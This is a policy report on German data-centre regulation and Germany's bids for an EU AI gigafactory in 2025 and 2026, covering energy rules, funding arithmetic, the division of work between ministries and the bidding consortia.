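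The forecast for 2030 dates from January 2025, before the government set its target. If electricity use doubled along with capacity, data centres would need almost 43 TWh in 2030, roughly the level forecast for 2035. More efficient cooling or lower use of the installed equipment would reduce that figure. When the AfD asked for a separate forecast for AI data centres, BMDS said it had none.

Under the Energy Efficiency Act, data centre operators have had to cover half of their consumption with renewable electricity since January 2024. The share is to rise to 100% from 1 January 2027. The rule applies to annual accounts, so an operator can buy enough renewable electricity on paper and still use power from gas or coal on a windless evening.

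BMWE's bill to amend the Act would relax this rule. According to Tageblatt's *Regierung lockert Effizienzregeln für Rechenzentren* (2026), the cabinet agreed on 24 June to give data centres more time to switch to renewable power and meet the efficiency requirements. BMDS nevertheless described the bill in July as more ambitious on efficiency, because it tightens the limit for power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment. The German average is 1.43, so cooling and other building systems add 43% to what the computers need. A stricter limit with a later deadline would explain both descriptions.

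The government also wants to let operators withhold trade secrets from the energy data they publish. The Left party objected that this would make it harder to judge the environmental effects of the expansion. BMDS replied that EU law allows the exception.

Parliament had not changed the renewable rule by late October 2026, ten weeks before the 100% requirement was due to start, so operators could not be sure that they would get more time. The Bundestag first debated the bill during the night of 24 to 25 September. Before the committee hearing, Oder (2026), in *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz*, reported that environmental groups and the industry were clearly split over the looser rules. On 23 October, Burtscher (2026), in *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, accused the government of giving in to large technology companies and still described the changes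 as plans.

### Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud

The most visible new AI data centre is a company project that neither ministry initiated. Deutsche Telekom, together with Nvidia, opened the Industrial AI Cloud in Munich in February 2026 at a cost of about €1 billion. Companies rent computing power there to train and run their own AI systems. The capacity has sold out, and Telekom is extending the site to 20 MW for nearly €250 million, without waiting for a public programme or using state money. Telekom has also set conditions for taking part in a much larger gigafactory.

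Wildberger cited the project in April as evidence of Germany's momentum and called it an industrial "AI factory", though it is not one of the EU's AI factories. Its customers pay commercial prices instead of applying for free computing time. One customer is the BMWE-funded project behind the language model Soofi, so some federal money reaches the Munich facility as ordinary revenue.

Full order books show that companies will pay for AI computing in Germany despite high electricity prices, but they are weaker evidence that the government can reach its target. To do so, Germany needs roughly 1,500 MW of additional AI capacity by 2030, or about 75 sites the size of the extended one in Munich. Sites on that scale will need new grid connections.

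### Overlaps and delays

There is little evidence so far that BMDS and BMFTR are paying for the same computers. BMFTR funds machines for research and shares their cost with EuroHPC and the states, while BMDS tries to improve conditions for private investors. The strategy covers both efforts, including BMFTR's plans for university computing centres and quantum computers. BMFTR's planned research on sustainable data centres could also help private investors save energy.

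Most of the documented delays arise between BMDS and BMWE. BMDS is responsible for the expansion target but depends on two BMWE bills that were still before parliament seven months after the cabinet adopted the strategy. Reiche and environment minister Carsten Schneider also had to agree on the grid package before it could go to the cabinet, according to *Kabinett beschließt Netzpaket und Aus für feste Einspeisevergütung* (2026). The cabinet adopted the package together with a reform of renewable-energy subsidies, so better connections for data centres were tied to a much wider negotiation on energy policy.

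The work of BMDS and BMFTR overlaps most on the planned AI gigafactory, which is to serve both companies and researchers. BMFTR answered parliament's questions about federal support for it in December 2025, and BMDS did so in July 2026.

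## Germany's bids for an EU AI gigafactory, 2025 to 2026

An AI gigafactory is a data centre for developing and running very large AI models, with at least three times the computing power of JUPITER. Companies are to build and operate it, while the EU and the host country buy some of its computing time for researchers, public offices and smaller firms. It therefore concerns both BMDS and BMFTR. The CDU, CSU and SPD promised in their 2025 coalition agreement to bring at least one gigafactory to Germany.

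### From the coalition's promise to the EU call

The European Commission invited non-binding expressions of interest between April and June 2025 and received 76, from 16 member states. Six were reportedly for sites in Germany, according to *Pläne für eine europäische KI-Gigafabrik in Deutschland* (Lemke, Bremer and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions from the Left party. The interested parties included Deutsche Telekom, the Schwarz Group (the retailer behind Lidl and Kaufland), the cloud company Ionos, the Bavarian state government and Silicon Saxony, an industry network. Bavaria's science ministry told the state parliament (Bayerischer Landtag) that the state's project was called "Blue Swan".

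BMFTR set out the federal position in August 2025, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Zum möglichen Aufbau einer KI-Gigafabrik in Deutschland* (2025). The government had held confidential talks with every company that approached it but had not tried to steer any company's decision to take part. BMFTR considered doing so inappropriate because a gigafactory was essentially a commercial venture.

EU rules later limited the government's role further. Before the call, EuroHPC JU, the joint undertaking that runs the competition, issued guidance barring member states' governments from discussing the content of bids with individual consortia. Governments could hold market consultations open to everyone, but would have no part in evaluating or selecting bids. Neither BMFTR nor BMDS could therefore choose a German candidate, though they could promise money, organise public demand and improve conditions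 for all bidders.

The timetable slipped several times:

| Step | Expected in August 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the formal call | End of 2025 | 30 July 2026 |
| Deadline for large sites | Not set | 3 December 2026 |
| Deadline for medium-sized sites | Not set | 4 February 2027 |
| Selection of winners | By the end of June 2026 | Early 2027, according to the July plan |
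| Start of operation | Left to the companies | Within 18 months of signing the contract |

The EU first had to amend the regulation governing EuroHPC, and the new version took effect on 20 January 2026. EuroHPC then had to conclude a purchasing agreement with the states that wanted to contribute. Its guidance gave February 2026 as the earliest date for the call, but by June the expected date was early July, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026).

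Tenders were originally due on 12 November. EuroHPC JU later moved the deadline to 3 December, and on 5 November it extended the deadline again for medium-sized sites only, so that all member states could complete their budget procedures. For technical reasons, bidders for both sizes had to enter their tenders again.

### What the call offers and requires

The rules are in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The Commission had originally planned up to five gigafactories, but the call provides for up to seven, in two sizes:

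| | Medium-sized site (Lot 1) | Large site (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned number | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum processors, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum processors, full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power for computing, full size | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU contribution, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU contribution, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

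The processor numbers refer to the performance of Nvidia's H100 chip. A site with newer, faster chips needs fewer of them to qualify.

One or more participating states must at least match the EU contribution. The EU limits its share to 17% of the investment in computing equipment, not counting buildings and running costs. If the host country pays the same amount, public money can cover up to 34% of the equipment investment. Only the contributions for the first phase are firm, and the rest depend on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

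The EU and the states provide this money by buying computing time at an agreed price, not through a construction grant. They pay in instalments over five years, starting when the site is ready to operate, so a consortium must raise the whole investment itself. Under the earlier guidance, bidders could choose between this model and an upfront contribution to the equipment. The final terms are therefore harder on companies that need cash during construction.

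To be eligible, the members of a consortium must together have had an average turnover above €200 million a year over the last three financial years. Within the past three years, they must also have:

- built an AI facility or data centre with at least 5 MW of computing load
- operated a facility of that size
- earned at least €5 million from selling AI infrastructure services to a range of customers

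The coordinator of the consortium must be under EU control. American companies can still take part as suppliers, partners or customers.

EuroHPC scores the eligible tenders with help from independent experts. Technical quality and financial feasibility each count for 40% of the score, and the expected effect on Europe's AI industry and independence counts for 20%. EuroHPC eliminates tenders that score below 60 out of 100, then ranks the rest by combining this score with the size of the site, its services and the price of computing time.

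The coalition's wording, "at least one", is optimistic under these rules. EuroHPC JU expects the sites to be spread over at least seven member states (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). With at most seven winners, that leaves roughly one per country, although a cross-border project could put a smaller site in another. The German consortia are therefore competing with each other as well as with foreign bidders.

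### How much Germany would have to pay

In August 2025, the Commission estimated that one gigafactory would cost €3 billion to €5 billion. Investors were to pay about two thirds, leaving about €1 billion to €1.67 billion in public funding. With the EU and Germany paying equal shares of that, Germany would have paid about €500 million to €830 million.

The government first planned to contribute €805 million from the special fund, according to a paper for the Bundestag's budget committee cited by Lemke and colleagues. That contribution was enough for a project costing up to about €4.8 billion, which covered almost the whole range of possible costs.

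In August 2026, BMFTR announced an increase of about €200 million, to a total of €1 billion, according to *Bund stockt KI-Gigafactory-Förderung auf eine Milliarde Euro auf* (2026). The new sum fits the terms of the call:

| Basis | Minimum German share | Compared with €805 million | Compared with €1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 terms, €3 billion project | €500 million | €305 million to spare | €500 million to spare |
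| 2025 terms, €5 billion project | About €833 million | About €28 million short | About €167 million to spare |
| Call, medium-sized site, both phases | Up to €500 million | €305 million to spare | €500 million to spare |
| Call, large site, both phases | Up to €1 billion | €195 million short | Exact match |

The exact match suggests that Germany is backing a large site. According to EuroHPC's preliminary presentation in June, each state would have to choose one of the two sizes. If Germany chose the large one, the extra time EuroHPC granted in November does not help German bidders.

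Germany may end up paying less than €1 billion. Its firm share for the first phase of a large site is only €200 million. The EU pays up to 17% of the cost of computing equipment, so a consortium would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment to receive the full EU contribution of €1 billion over both phases. The call estimates the total cost of a gigafactory at "at least" €4 billion to €5 billion. Even if all of that went on equipment, the EU would pay at most €680 million to €850 million, and Germany would need to match only that amount.

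Germany's funding also depends on the EU's. If the states offer more than the EU contributes, they normally reduce their share to match. They can spend more to buy additional computing time, but the extra spending must comply with EU state aid rules. If the next EU budget contains less for gigafactories than planned, Germany could not pay out the rest of its €1 billion on the same terms.

### Which ministry leads

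BMFTR has the stronger claim to lead responsibility, because the organisational decree assigned it "Gigafactories". It also announced the higher funding in August 2026.

BMDS has nevertheless done part of the work. It hosted a six-hour workshop on 14 January 2026, and the government invited industry representatives and state secretaries from the federal and state governments. According to a report in the business newspaper Handelsblatt, cited by Lemke and colleagues, the aim was an internal commitment to direct federal and state demand for computing power to a German gigafactory. The government had already asked the states how many processors they needed.

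In March 2026 the Left party put 39 questions to the government, starting with how it had divided responsibility and the lead between BMFTR and BMDS. Searches have found no government answer, so the exact division is unconfirmed. The other evidence suggests that BMFTR leads on the EU competition and the funding, while BMDS organises demand from public offices. Both ministries have answered parliamentary questions about the gigafactory, but each replied for the whole government, so their answers are weak evidence of who leads.

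The two ministries will also have to agree on who may use the computing time that Germany buys, which EuroHPC leaves to each member state. At a large site, 60% of the publicly purchased time is initially for development platforms and direct access to the machines, which, according to the call, are particularly suitable for scientists and AI developers. The other 40% is for ready-made AI services, mainly for public administrations and smaller companies. Scientists and AI developers largely fall under BMFTR's responsibilities, and public administrations under those of BMDS. The contracting authorities can deviate from this mix by up to 10% in the first contract and change it in later ones.

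### Anchor customers and Telekom's objections

A gigafactory operator must spend billions on chips before it earns anything, and those chips lose value as faster ones appear. Banks and investors are more likely to provide the money if the operator has long contracts with anchor customers, which under the call are the EU and the participating countries. Orders from ministries, state governments or universities would reduce the risk further.

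Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, objected in November 2026 that too little of a gigafactory's use was guaranteed. He also criticised reserving 60% of its capacity for the public sector.

The terms of the call support his first objection. For a large site, the firm public purchases total €400 million, half from the EU and half from the host state. That is €80 million a year over five years, for a project that will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion at full size. Even if the second phase receives all its funding, private customers will have to cover about two thirds of the equipment costs and most of the cost of buildings, electricity and staff. Telekom has sold all the capacity at its Munich centre without public guarantees, but a large gigafactory would need more than seven times as much power as that centre after its extension.

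The call's rules on funding and services do not reserve 60% of a gigafactory for the public sector. Their only 60% figure is the share of publicly purchased time set aside for development platforms and direct access. Höttges may have been referring to this figure or to a separate German plan.

A public share of 60% is also implausible given the costs. If the EU and Germany contributed equally, public payments could cover at most 34% of the equipment costs. If public users received 60% of the capacity over the equipment's working life in return, those payments would cover only about 57% of the equipment costs for their share, and the operator would still have to pay for electricity and staff. A consortium could make a profit on these terms only if its private customers paid far more.

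The two objections are also hard to reconcile. If public bodies had to pay for 60% of the capacity, much of the use would be assured. Both objections could hold only if the operator had to keep capacity free without a guaranteed buyer. The call comes close to this in one respect, because the operator must make its best efforts to give public users a large undivided block of processors for exceptionally heavy work, such as training a large model. That could disrupt other customers' work, but the operator does not have to keep a fixed block in reserve.

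Several parts of government could provide more assured demand:

- **BMFTR** could use its gigafactory funding to buy computing time for research and pass it on to universities and institutes.
- **BMDS** could include the gigafactory in its plans for federal IT. Its approval right does not let it order other ministries to buy a service.
- **The states** would have to commit their own administrations and universities.

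BMDS is therefore the natural ministry to organise demand from the administration, but it can commit only its own budget. The January workshop was an attempt to get around this limit by agreement. The Left party asked what the participants had promised and how much computing power the states had requested, but no figures have emerged.

Large American cloud companies could probably use a gigafactory's full capacity sooner than German public offices could. The call allows them to become anchor customers and run their part of the capacity themselves, partly exempt from the rules on European control. The KI Bundesverband (2026), an association of German AI companies, had warned in March against dependence on such providers and wanted EuroHPC to exclude any consortium dominated by them. The call partly meets this demand by requiring an EU-controlled coordinator, but an American company could still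 become the most important customer. That would make the project easier to finance but leave less computing power for European users.

### The German consortia in December 2026

Telekom and the Schwarz Group submitted separate expressions of interest in 2025, but by early 2026 they were reportedly discussing a joint gigafactory. In August, ELEKTRONIKPRAXIS's *EU startet KI-Gigafactories* (2026) listed Telekom, Ionos and Schwarz Digits, the Schwarz Group's IT division, as German applicants. By the end of the year, the construction company Hochtief and the data-centre operator Polarise were also among the bidders.

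Handelsblatt reported in December that Vodafone and Ionos had left Hochtief's group. Hochtief is large enough to meet the turnover requirement and knows how to build data centres, but a bidder must also have experience operating them and selling AI services. Ionos, a cloud provider, was an obvious source of that experience. Hochtief could replace Ionos with another partner or rely on a subcontractor that would do the work.

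The departures are more serious because tenders for large sites were due on 3 December, and consortia can change their membership after submission only under narrow conditions. The experts also award up to 12 points for a consortium's experience, know-how and governance, and reject any tender with fewer than seven.

A company named as a bidder may not have submitted a tender. A German group that missed the December deadline could still apply for a medium-sized site until February, but it might not receive German money if the government has committed to a large one.

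Even if a German consortium won, its gigafactory would probably not reach full size by 2028, the AI roadmap's target year. Euronews' *Für neue KI-Generation* (2026) reported that the sites were to be ready by mid-2028. The companies have up to 18 months after signing the contract to open a site, so if they signed in spring 2027, they could open as late as autumn 2028. A large site would need only 40,000 of its 100,000 processors at opening. The operator would then have up to a year to add the rest once further public funding was available.

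### Causes of the delays

The EU procedure caused most of the delay. The amended regulation, the purchasing agreement and the late call held up bidders in every member state, and no German ministry could have opened the competition earlier. The second phase is uncertain because the EU has not yet adopted the budget that is to pay for it.

The changes in Hochtief's group and Höttges's concern about demand are mainly commercial problems. Companies must judge whether they can sell enough computing time to repay several billion euros. That decision is harder because the call delays public payments until the site is ready, but dividing the work differently between the German ministries would not change those terms.

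There is much less evidence of friction between BMFTR and BMDS. They have had no recorded public dispute over the gigafactory, and the government raised its funding within about a week of the call's publication. The clearest weakness is in organising demand, because no single ministry can give a bidder a firm order on behalf of all public users beyond the joint EU purchase. BMFTR announces the federal money, BMDS brings together the public offices that might use the site, and the states decide for themselves.
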